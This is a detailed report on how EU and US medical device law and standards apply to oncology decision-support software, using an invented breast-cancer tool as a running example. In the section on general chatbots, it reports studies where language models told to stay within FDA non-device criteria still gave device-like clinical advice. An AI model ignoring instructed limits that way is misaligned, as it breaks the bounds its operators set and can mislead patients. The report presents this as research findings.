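# Medical device rules for oncology decision-support software: ISO 13485, IEC 62304, CE marking and updates

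## What decision-support software is and how law and standards fit together

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care. In oncology, the simplest kind is a calculator. A staging calculator takes the size of a tumour, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer and any distant spread, and returns a stage. A prognostic calculator estimates survival with and without a given treatment. PREDICT Breast, a free British website, does this for patients who have had breast surgery. Phone apps such as ONCOassist combine many calculators. Other tools flag patients who should have a genetic test, and the most complex read a patient's record and propose a treatment.

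Much of this software is legally a medical device, so its maker must show that it is built, tested and maintained under controlled processes. Makers mostly do this by following two international standards. ISO 13485 covers the company's quality management system (QMS), the documented processes by which it designs, makes, checks and corrects its products. IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle. Neither standard is a law, and the two differ in legal standing.

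### An example tool

To make the rules easier to follow, the rest of this report applies them to an invented software tool. Its manufacturer, also invented, sells it to hospitals for use when doctors and patients decide on further treatment after surgery for early breast cancer. The tool has three functions, F1, F2 and F3.

F1 is a survival formula with published coefficients. Its inputs are the patient's age, the tumour's size and grade, the number of lymph nodes with cancer, and whether the tumour carries hormone receptors and the protein HER2, which determine what drugs can work. F1 estimates the chance of surviving ten years with surgery alone and with each additional treatment.

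F2 is a machine-learning model that predicts recurrence. The manufacturer fitted it to the records of past patients, and clinicians cannot read the rule it learned. It takes F1's inputs, further findings from the pathology report and, if the laboratory has run the test, a gene-expression score. It returns the probability that the cancer will come back elsewhere in the body within ten years and labels that risk low, intermediate or high.

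F3 is a language model, the technology behind chatbots. It drafts a treatment proposal for the tumour board, the meeting where surgeons, oncologists and pathologists agree on a plan. Its inputs are the results of F1 and F2, the patient's clinic letters and the text of treatment guidelines. An oncologist edits and signs the draft.

### How a wrong output reaches a patient

The tool harms patients only through the decisions it informs, which makes the harm hard to see. Suppose a pathology report is late, the node count is blank, and F1 treats the blank as zero. It then overestimates survival and underestimates the benefit of chemotherapy, which no longer seems worth the side effects, so the doctor and patient decide against it. If the cancer returns four years later, nobody is likely to trace it to the blank field, because cancer also returns in patients who had good advice. The opposite error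 leads to months of toxic treatment that the patient did not need but that appears to have worked.

Software can also give misleading results without a bug. A formula fitted to patients treated before modern HER2 drugs were available will give outdated odds, even if it is coded correctly.

The clinician is the last safeguard, but can catch only the errors a clinician is able to check for. An oncologist who doubts F1's result can re-enter the inputs on another website. They can't check F2's result this way, and its 14% looks as plausible as 24%. The danger with F3 is that it produces a fluent page that leaves out the heart condition mentioned in the third clinic letter.

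### Who answers for what

The manufacturer is whoever places the device on the market under their own name and is legally responsible for it. Swiss device law closely follows the EU's, and eHealth Suisse's *Guide for app developers, manufacturers and distributors* (2022) describes companies as solely responsible for conformity and obliged to prove it at any time.

The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states in labelling, instructions and promotion. It determines whether software is a device and, if so, its risk class under the law. If the manufacturer describes F2 as background information in the example tool's instructions but promises on a sales slide that it "tells you who can skip chemotherapy", the claim on the slide is also part of the intended purpose.

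The manufacturer then assembles the technical documentation, which shows that the device meets the legal requirements. For the example tool, this would include the description and intended purpose, the software's design, the risk analysis, the test results, the clinical evidence and the plan for monitoring the product in use. Once the documentation is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. No authority awards the mark, which is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the applicable EU law.

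For devices above the lowest EU risk class, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it may affix the CE mark. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices, and it charges the manufacturer for the work. It audits the QMS and examines the technical documentation before issuing the certificate. National authorities act mostly afterwards, when they police the market, receive reports of serious incidents and can order a product off sale. Switzerland divides the work in the same way, and eHealth Suisse notes that the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, supervises devices but does not certify them.

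In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both jobs. It reviews the manufacturer's submission, where the device needs one, and later inspects the company and oversees recalls. Great Britain divides the work as the EU does, but its assessors are called approved bodies and its authority is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

The hospital buys the tool, connects it to its own systems, trains staff and reports what goes wrong. A hospital that alters the tool or resells it for a new purpose can take on the manufacturer's duties. The clinician decides on treatment and remains professionally responsible for that decision, regardless of the tool's output.

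### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745 (MDR), states in fairly general terms what a device must achieve. The technical detail is in standards, which are voluntary. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) consists of member states' representatives and is chaired by the Commission. Its *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), which is not binding, says that neither notified bodies nor national authorities may impose a particular standard, apart from narrow exceptions such as the symbols on labels. The MDCG's reading is better than that of eHealth Suisse's guide, which describes harmonised standards as mandatory, because the EU's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as something that is not compulsory to follow.

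A standard can gain a presumption of conformity, which means that a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission first asks the two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard to support a particular law. They usually take an international text from ISO or IEC and add an Annex Z, a table that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover. Consultants and then the Commission check the result. If it passes, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies from that day.

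The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed in Annex Z. Where the table marks a requirement as partly covered, the manufacturer must meet the rest by other means. A manufacturer may also choose an equivalent solution of its own instead of the standard, as the court confirmed in the 2023 *Orona* judgment, which the MDCG cites.

Standards not cited in the Official Journal still matter because the MDR requires manufacturers to develop software in accordance with the "state of the art", taking account of life-cycle principles, risk management, information security and testing. The law does not define this phrase, but the definitions the MDCG collects broadly describe what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced technology. The newest edition of a standard commonly counts as evidence of the state of the art.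 *Standards and the state of the art*, from the British standards body BSI, therefore advises manufacturers to consider the latest version even before the Official Journal cites it.

However, evidence of conformity is weaker than a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer that follows an uncited standard must still show in the technical documentation how doing so satisfies the law, for instance with a gap analysis. A manufacturer may lawfully take a different approach, but this is rarely attractive for a small company because it must show assessors, who probably know the standard well, that its alternative is equally effective.

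The American mechanism is simpler. The FDA keeps a public list of recognised consensus standards, including IEC 62304 with its 2015 amendment, and a manufacturer can submit a declaration of conformity to one of them in place of some of the detailed evidence. Using these standards is voluntary, as in Europe. However, since February 2026 the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485 by reference, which makes that standard compulsory for most manufacturers selling in the United States, though it remains optional in Europe.

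### Which of the two standards the EU has harmonised

Under the MDR, ISO 13485 is harmonised and IEC 62304 is not. Sources disagree on this, but readers can check the official list of harmonised standards, which is short.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) had 32 entries in its consolidated version of April 2025. EN ISO 13485:2016, the European edition of the QMS standard, is number 10, and EN ISO 14971:2019, on risk management, is number 16. There is no software standard. The amendments since then have not added one:

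- October 2025 brought surgical clothing, face masks and sterilisers, according to GMP Publishing's *EC: Updated List of Harmonised Standards for Medical Devices*.
- The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026), of January, dealt with implants, sterilisation, clinical investigations and connectors, among other things.
- In April 2026 the European Commission added three standards, on small steam sterilisers, steam boilers and hearing aids.
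- The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026), of June, added entries 52 to 65, from spectacle frames to washer-disinfectors.

The totals also agree. Casus Consulting (2026) counted 48 harmonised standards after the January decision. Three more in April and fourteen in June make 65, the figure that the industry association MedTech Europe gave in July in *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026). The European Commission's draft of the next amendment, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182 as regards harmonised standards* (2026), would add seven entries, again none for software.

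The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical software, likewise wrote in July 2026 that the amended IEC 62304 is not harmonised, though it represents the state of the art. However, DocMCP's online list *EU MDR Harmonised Standards* shows it as harmonised, but advises readers to check the Official Journal.

One likely source of the mistake is that the original 2006 text once had the status. It was entry 258 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/437* (2020), which listed standards for the directive that the MDR replaced. Article 3 of that decision bars anyone from using the old list to claim a presumption under the MDR, and the decision applied only until 26 May 2024. The European Commission has routinely written such clauses since a 2017 judgment about garden machinery, in which the court let a manufacturer keep relying on an old standard because nobody had explicitly repealed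 its listing.

The word "harmonised" can also cause confusion. Under the MDR, it covers only standards whose references the Official Journal has published. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 14.4.2021 on a standardisation request* (2021) asked CEN and CENELEC for an MDR version of EN 62304 by May 2024, in a table headed "existing harmonised standards to be revised". That heading does not mean that EN 62304 was already harmonised under the MDR.

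By Casus Consulting's count, the Commission had harmonised 17% of the 277 standards it had requested, so the lack of harmonisation does not imply a fault in IEC 62304. The Johner Institute reports that the committee plans to prepare the standard's Annex Z alongside its second edition, perhaps for 2029. Until then, the manufacturer of the example tool can claim a presumption of conformity for its QMS and risk management, within the limits of each standard's Annex Z, but must demonstrate the conformity of its software process itself.

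### The map of standards

Six standards matter for a tool of this kind.

| Standard | What it governs | On the MDR list, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | The company's quality management system | Yes |
| ISO 14971 | Finding, judging and controlling the device's risks | Yes |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining the software | No |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability, and above all errors in use | No |
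| IEC 82304-1 | Health software sold as a product without its own hardware | No |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security activities across the software's life | No |

The standards are sold separately but work together. ISO 13485 covers the whole company and its records. IEC 62304 assumes the company has such a quality management system and calls for risk management under ISO 14971. According to its abstract, IEC 62304 (*Medical device software*, 2006) does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. The example tool is such a device, so a manufacturer with perfect IEC 62304 records would still not have shown that the finished product serves its purpose in a clinic. IEC 82304-1 sets requirements for the whole product, including validation, and leaves the development process to IEC 62304.

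The blank node count shows how the standards connect. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists it as a hazard, estimates the harm and chooses a control. In this case, F1 must refuse to calculate when the field is empty. Under IEC 62304, that control becomes a software requirement, which a developer implements and a tester verifies. Usability work under IEC 62366-1 may then show that busy clinicians type a zero to get past the refusal, and the manufacturer adds this to the risk file as a new hazard. Security work under IEC 81001-5-1 examines who else could change the number on its way from the laboratory. Validation under IEC 82304-1 tests the finished tool with the people who will use it. If a hospital later reports that F1 calculated a result with the field blank, the complaint procedure under ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to investigate, correct the fault and reopen the risk analysis.

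## Deciding whether an oncology tool is a medical device

Before applying these standards, a manufacturer needs to know whether its software is a medical device. In the EU, it has to determine this itself. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, says on its page *Software* that this almost always requires a case-by-case assessment, for which the manufacturer is responsible.

All three of the example tool's functions are devices in the EU. In the United States, F1 can probably reach hospitals without FDA review, but F2 and F3 probably cannot.

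### The European test

The MDCG sets out five questions in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), the first revision of the 2019 document known as MDCG 2019-11. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found that the revision clarified the guidance without changing its substance.

The MDCG defines software broadly, as a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data. The definition applies whether the instructions run on a phone, on a hospital server or in the cloud, so the example tool clearly counts as software.

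The manufacturer must also determine whether the software is an accessory to another device or only drives or influences medical hardware. Software that only operates a laboratory analyser has no medical purpose of its own, and the manufacturer treats it as part of the analyser or as an accessory. The example tool controls no hardware, so its manufacturer goes on to the next question.

Software that only stores, archives, transmits or performs a "simple search" of data is not a medical device. This excludes a record system that only replaces the paper file. The MDCG's definition of simple search covers retrieving records by matching their metadata, but not natural-language search that contributes to a medical purpose. F3 would therefore not qualify for this exclusion even if its manufacturer described it as a search tool for guidelines.

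To be a medical device, software must act for the benefit of individual patients. Medical atlases, disease registers and generic treatment pathways do not, so the manufacturer could sell a browsable edition of the breast cancer guidelines without a CE mark. It could not do so if the software picked the branch of the guideline that fits a particular woman's tumour.

The final question is whether the software's purpose is medical. Under the MDR, medical purposes include diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease. F1 gives a prognosis, F2 makes a prediction and F3 proposes treatment. The MDCG also states that decision-support tools are devices. Its examples include software that calculates chemotherapy doses and software that ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA mutation, an inherited fault that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

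The MDCG states that the possibility of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software is a device. Risk matters later, when Rule 11 of the MDR sets the device class. Simplicity and openness do not exempt software either. F1 is a device even though anyone can reproduce it with a pocket calculator and the published paper.

A manufacturer can keep parts of a product outside the rules by dividing it into modules. If the example tool also booked tumour board meetings, the booking module would not be a device, provided the manufacturer told users exactly where the device begins and ends. But the manufacturer could not exclude a function that the medical part depends on. The screen where a clinician types the node count has no medical purpose of its own, but the manufacturer must assess it too because a badly designed screen can lead to wrong survival estimates.

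### Which EU regulation applies

Europe has two device regulations, and a manufacturer must know which one applies to its software. The MDR covers devices in general. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, 2017/746 (IVDR), covers products for examining blood, tissue and other specimens taken from the body, and has its own risk classes and evidence rules.

Software falls under the IVDR if it provides the kind of information a laboratory test provides and uses only data from in vitro diagnostic devices. If it also uses other data, the manufacturer must judge which source substantially drives the result. This judgement is qualitative, and the MDCG gives no threshold for it.

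The MDCG describes a program that reads raw sequencing data from a patient's tumour and identifies mutations and wider signatures such as tumour mutational burden, a count of how many mutations the tumour carries. The program clearly falls under the IVDR because all its data come from a laboratory instrument. The MDCG's reasoning is a little odd, since it refers to congenital data and predisposition to disease, whereas the program looks for changes that the tumour acquired during the patient's life. A better ground would be that the program describes a disease process and helps to predict response to treatment, which are both also in the IVDR's definition and lead to the same result.

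Much of the software used in digital pathology, in which a scanner turns glass slides into images, is not a medical device. A system that only stores, displays and sends slide images is outside both regulations. It becomes a device when it alters the images to aid diagnosis or makes complex measurements on them. Software that analyses CT scans falls under the MDR, but a slide carries a specimen from the body, so the MDCG puts software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious under the IVDR.

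Software with mixed inputs is harder to classify, and the MDCG gives two examples. One program estimates the chance of Down's syndrome in a fetus from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement. The blood markers are decisive, so the program is an in vitro diagnostic. Another program scores the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate, using heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, and lets the hospital add laboratory results. Those results do not decide the score, so the MDR applies.

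The example tool does not fit neatly under either the MDR or the IVDR. Nearly all the tumour data that F1 and F2 use comes from tissue that a surgeon removed. However, a pathologist's measurement of a tumour or count of lymph nodes is a human finding recorded in a report, not the output of a diagnostic device. The tests for hormone receptors and HER2 are in vitro diagnostics, but they provide only some of the inputs. F2's gene-expression score is optional, like the laboratory results in the deterioration score. The manufacturer can therefore justify applying the MDR to the whole tool, and should record its reasons. If it retrained F2 so that the gene-expression score was compulsory and dominated the prediction, the IVDR would be more appropriate.

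### The American test

American law starts from a similar definition of a device, but Congress carved out an exception. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
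- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

How much this exempts depends on how the FDA interprets it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

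The limits on data exclude more oncology software than their wording suggests. The FDA treats a single potassium result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. It also treats genetic sequences and files listing the variants in a patient's DNA as patterns. It considers a written radiology report medical information, but the scan it describes an image.

The FDA recommends that, to satisfy the condition on independent review, the manufacturer state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what inputs it needs. The manufacturer should also describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The output should show the clinician any gaps in the patient's data. For example, F1 would have to flag the blank node count.

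### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance had been stricter, and critics in industry and Congress thought it went beyond the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions condition by condition in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

The largest change concerns single recommendations. In 2022 the FDA regarded software as a device if it gave the clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options. This was a problem for developers when good practice allowed only one answer. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the condition on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

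This discretion is not an exemption, because the FDA can still withdraw it, as Gonzalez and Newberger note. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (Covington, 2026) that the FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. This is hard to establish in oncology, where two tumour boards can reasonably disagree about the same patient.

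The FDA also relaxed its treatment of risk scores. Its 2022 guidance treated any probability or score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made nearly every prognostic calculator a device. The FDA deleted that passage and added risk scores to its examples of enforcement discretion. One of these is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genomic data without established relevance. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the 24-hour version leaves no time for independent review and the genomic version fails the conditions on data. Nobody has said where the line falls between 24 hours and several years, but F1 and F2, which predict ten years ahead,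 are well past it.

The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but its main reason has changed. It used to say that such software failed the condition on recommendations. Now it mainly says that the software fails the condition on independent review, because a clinician in a hurry cannot check the reasoning. This rarely affects software for tumour boards, but an alarm for sepsis in chemotherapy patients would still be a device.

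The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the same place. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, so that they may follow bad advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. When the FDA judges whether a clinician can really review a recommendation, it considers how automated the software is as well as how urgent the decision is. Failure to act is the main concern with F3, since an oncologist editing a well-written draft gets no prompt about the heart condition that the draft leaves out.

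### The FDA's oncology examples

The guidance contains many worked examples, and those on cancer show how small a difference in design can change the answer.

| What the software does | Device? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has confirmed | No | It uses a reported finding and offers options |
| Lists approved lung cancer drugs after a clinician enters the result of an authorised test for EGFR mutations | No | A discrete test result is medical information |
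| Recommends approved drugs from a file of the variants that a sequencer found | Yes | The file is a pattern |
| Suggests considering extra breast screening, from family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status | No | It uses information already in the record |
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by results in clinical studies and supplies the full study reports | No | The clinician can check the basis |
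| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases | Yes | The clinician cannot see which inputs it used or which mattered most |
| Plans radiotherapy from CT or MR images | Yes | It analyses images and directs treatment |

Every "no" in the table assumes that the clinician can review the basis for the output. The programs in the two lung cancer and sequencing entries both match a mutation to a drug, and their clinical reasoning may be identical. In one, a person types in the result of an authorised test, while in the other the software interprets the sequencer's variant file itself. An oncologist would find a mistake in that interpretation very hard to spot, so it makes sense to distinguish between the two programs.

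The mammogram example is the most relevant to machine learning. The manufacturer named the users and patients, described the outputs, reported summary performance and trained the algorithm on data from ten clinical sites. The tool still failed because clinicians could not tell which data the algorithm took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

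### The example tool under both tests

F1 closely resembles one of the FDA's examples, a program that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant from a patient's characteristics and published evidence. The program supports planning and shared decision-making, and a clinician reviews its output. The FDA would not enforce device requirements against that program. F1 uses ordinary findings from a pathology report, its coefficients are public, and nobody needs the result within the hour. Its manufacturer could reasonably sell it in the United States without a submission, as long as the user is a clinician. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device, so this reasoning would no longer apply if F1 had a patient login.

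F2 is a harder case. Its inputs are probably acceptable, because the FDA generally accepts a diagnostic test result as medical information when the clinician uses the test in line with its FDA-required labelling. A gene-expression score from an authorised test could therefore qualify. A score from an unauthorised test, or from one used in patients for whom it has not been validated, would be more doubtful. The larger obstacle is independent review. The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the logic applied to their patient, but it does not require the model to be as simple as a formula, and it lists AI and machine learning among the methods that a manufacturer might summarise for users. An output of only "14%, low risk" fails for the same reasons as the mammogram software. With full disclosure and a display of the main factors behind each prediction, F2 might qualify, although a cautious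 manufacturer would plan for FDA review.

It is sensible to assume that F3 is a device. The FDA applies enforcement discretion to a similar example, software that drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. But that discretion covers only cases where one option is clinically appropriate. After breast surgery there are often several, and F3 drafts a single proposal. The manufacturer could redesign F3 to list options with the guideline passage supporting each, but it would still take F2's result as an input, so a clinician who cannot review F2 could not fully review F3. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how products based on generative AI could meet the conditions.

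| Function | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| F1, survival formula | Device | Probably no enforcement, if clinicians are the users |
| F2, recurrence predictor | Device | Probably a device, unless clinicians can review each prediction |
| F3, drafted proposal | Device | Probably a device |

The answers differ because European law classifies software by what it is for, regardless of how clearly its reasoning is explained. Congress also made classification depend on whether a clinician can check the software's work, which gives American developers a reason to build tools whose reasoning is visible.

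The weakness of the American approach is that users who can check a result may not do so. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the new guidance but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that the looser rules make research on these tools more urgent.

The opposite complaint is that device status makes products worse. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, reports in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that developers remove useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts and specific probabilities, to avoid becoming device manufacturers. Its evidence on probabilities is a study from 2025, when the 2022 guidance still applied. The FDA has since removed much of the incentive to leave out probabilities, but developers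 still have an incentive to leave out urgent alerts.

### General chatbots

A general chatbot is usually not a medical device under EU or US law, even if a patient pastes in the same pathology report, asks what treatment to have and gets an answer much like F3's draft. Device status under both laws depends on the use the maker intends, and makers of general chatbots commonly state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

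Several studies suggest that such statements describe actual use poorly. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device, instructed them to stay within those criteria, and then posed clinical scenarios. Both models still readily produced device-like advice, including in emergencies.

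Medical disclaimers in the answers have also become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

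A model that is accurate on its own may not help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios using either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, so the figures may not hold today. But the gap arose from how people and models interacted, so testing the models alone would have missed it.

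The main argument for regulating chatbots by what they do is consistency. The manufacturer of F3 has to produce clinical evidence and monitor its product for years, while a general chatbot can offer the same proposal under a disclaimer. This difference rewards manufacturers for being vague about a product's purpose. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) describes manufacturers who avoid explicit medical claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants Congress to have the FDA close this loophole, according to *Breaking News* (2026), a repost of a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT.

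However, a device assessment needs a defined use to test. F2 makes one prediction for one group of patients, so a study can measure how often it is right, while a general chatbot answers questions about any disease, from anyone, phrased in any way. A rule based only on software's capabilities could also cover word processors and search engines that use the same models, and could lead companies to block health questions altogether, including from people who have nobody else to ask. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) takes the narrower legal position that the FDA should not extend the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition.

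A workable middle course is to give more weight to the maker's conduct. Promotional claims already count towards the intended purpose under the MDR, so a company that advertises its chatbot as a way to choose between cancer treatments should not be able to avoid medical device rules through a disclaimer in its terms of service. This approach would not cover truly general products, so it would not address any harm they cause.

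The FDA has begun to consider generative AI separately. In 2026 it published a discussion paper that sorts such devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers, not clinicians, to answer for safety and performance. The FDA's paper concerns products that are already devices, so it does not by itself settle whether a chatbot is a device when its maker disclaims medical use.

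### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

Some oncology software never reaches the market because a hospital's own staff write it. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts such tools from most of the regulation, including the CE mark and the notified body. The tool must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in the MDR's first annex, and the hospital must satisfy these conditions:

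- It does not transfer the tool to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the tool under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs, or meet them well enough.
- It documents the design, intended purpose and performance in enough detail for an authority to check them, and makes sure that the tool matches that documentation.
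- It publishes a declaration that identifies the tool and explains any safety requirement it does not fully meet.
- It gives the authority information on request, reviews experience from clinical use and corrects what goes wrong.

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale, and member states may restrict particular types of device.

The condition about equivalent products is the hardest to meet. Suppose a cancer centre has written its own recurrence predictor, and the example tool then goes on sale with a CE mark. Saving the licence fee would not justify keeping the centre's own version, but evidence that F2 performs badly in patients over 80, whom the centre often treats, might. The ban on transfer also prevents the centre from passing its predictor to a neighbouring hospital that belongs to a different legal entity. Hospital laboratories that write their own tumour-sequencing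 software face similar conditions under the IVDR, where the one on equivalent products applies only from the end of 2030.

In the United States, the same four conditions apply to decision-support software whether a company or a hospital wrote it. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), wants Congress to create a separate regime for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (RAPS) supported the plan. It builds on the concern he raised in *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* (AEI, 2025) that device status could keep analytical tools out of the record systems where they would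 be most useful.

There is a good case for treating academic centres differently, because they can test a model on their own patients, watch the results and switch it off the same day. They also have no sales to lose. The University of California's health system has made a related request in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (UC Health, 2026). A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a trial.

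One objection is that the hospital would develop, use and judge the model itself, with its own reputation at stake. Another is that the regime would be unfair to community hospitals, which treat many cancer patients but rarely have data scientists. Rules designed for academic centres would do little for them unless those centres could share their models, and then the main safeguard, testing on local patients, would be lost.

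In *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* (Penn LDI), from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, contributors argue for one national system of oversight rather than another special regime, though not in reply to Gottlieb. One of them, Bergman, proposes a federal office, funded by developers' fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. That would suit a product sold nationally better than a model that one hospital built for its own clinic and retrains every few months.

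## Finding the CE risk class and what it triggers

Since all three functions of the example tool are medical devices in the EU, the manufacturer must next find their risk class. The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). The class determines whether a notified body must assess the product and how much of the technical documentation that body examines. If the software contains AI, the class also determines whether the strictest duties of the EU's AI Act apply.

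On the usual reading of the EU's guidance, F1 falls in class IIa, and F2 and F3 fall in class IIb. A literal reading of the law could put all three in class III, alongside pacemakers and artificial heart valves.

### What Rule 11 provides

Annex VIII of the MDR contains 22 classification rules. Rule 11 deals with software and has three parts:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
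- Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa. It rises to class IIb if it monitors vital ones, such as breathing, and a change could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is class I.

The MDCG considers that practically all medical software provides information for decisions, so the first part of the rule covers nearly all of it. Little is left for class I. The MDCG's class I examples are an app that predicts fertile days for couples trying to conceive and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking.

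If several rules fit a device, the strictest one applies. Software that controls another device also cannot have a lower class than that device.

The words "may cause" create the difficulty for oncology. If F1 treats a blank node count as zero, a patient may decline chemotherapy and die when the cancer returns. Her decision may have caused her death, which on a literal reading puts F1 in class III. The same reasoning applies to almost any tool that influences cancer treatment, even if such an error would harm one patient in 100,000, because Rule 11 mentions the severity of harm but not its probability.

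*Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11*, by the regulatory consultancy Cite Medical, objects to the rule on these grounds. The consultancy expects software that selects drugs or calculates chemotherapy doses to end up in class III. Chemotherapy dose calculators were class I under the old law.

### The MDCG's table

The MDCG's guidance softens Rule 11 by borrowing a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The framework, published in 2014, considers how serious the patient's situation is and how much weight the software's information carries. The MDCG matched its categories to the MDR's classes:

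| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the IMDRF's terms, a situation is critical if accurate and timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if people act on its output immediately or soon. It drives management if it guides the next test or treatment, and it informs management if it only sets out options or background.

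Two of the MDCG's examples concern cancer, and they are at opposite ends of the top row. The program that ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA mutation is class IIa. The MDCG calls cancer a critical disease but considers that the ranking only informs the doctor. A program that analyses skin images for melanoma is class III because it diagnoses cancer, although the scanner it controls is class IIa.

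The main argument for the table is that Rule 11 was meant to mirror the IMDRF's framework, as the MDCG explains. A May 2025 draft of the revised guidance also includes probability in its interpretation of the rule, limiting the higher classes to decisions that are "reasonably likely" to have such an impact if based on incorrect information. Sideri (2025), in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, found that the revision left the core principles unchanged.

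However, Rule 11 does not distinguish between driving and informing a decision, or contain the words "reasonably likely". The MDCG describes its table as illustrative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Cite Medical therefore doubts that everyone will apply the table the same way. The columns are also hard to tell apart. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs guides the next treatment, so the MDCG could as easily have put its BRCA example in class IIb.

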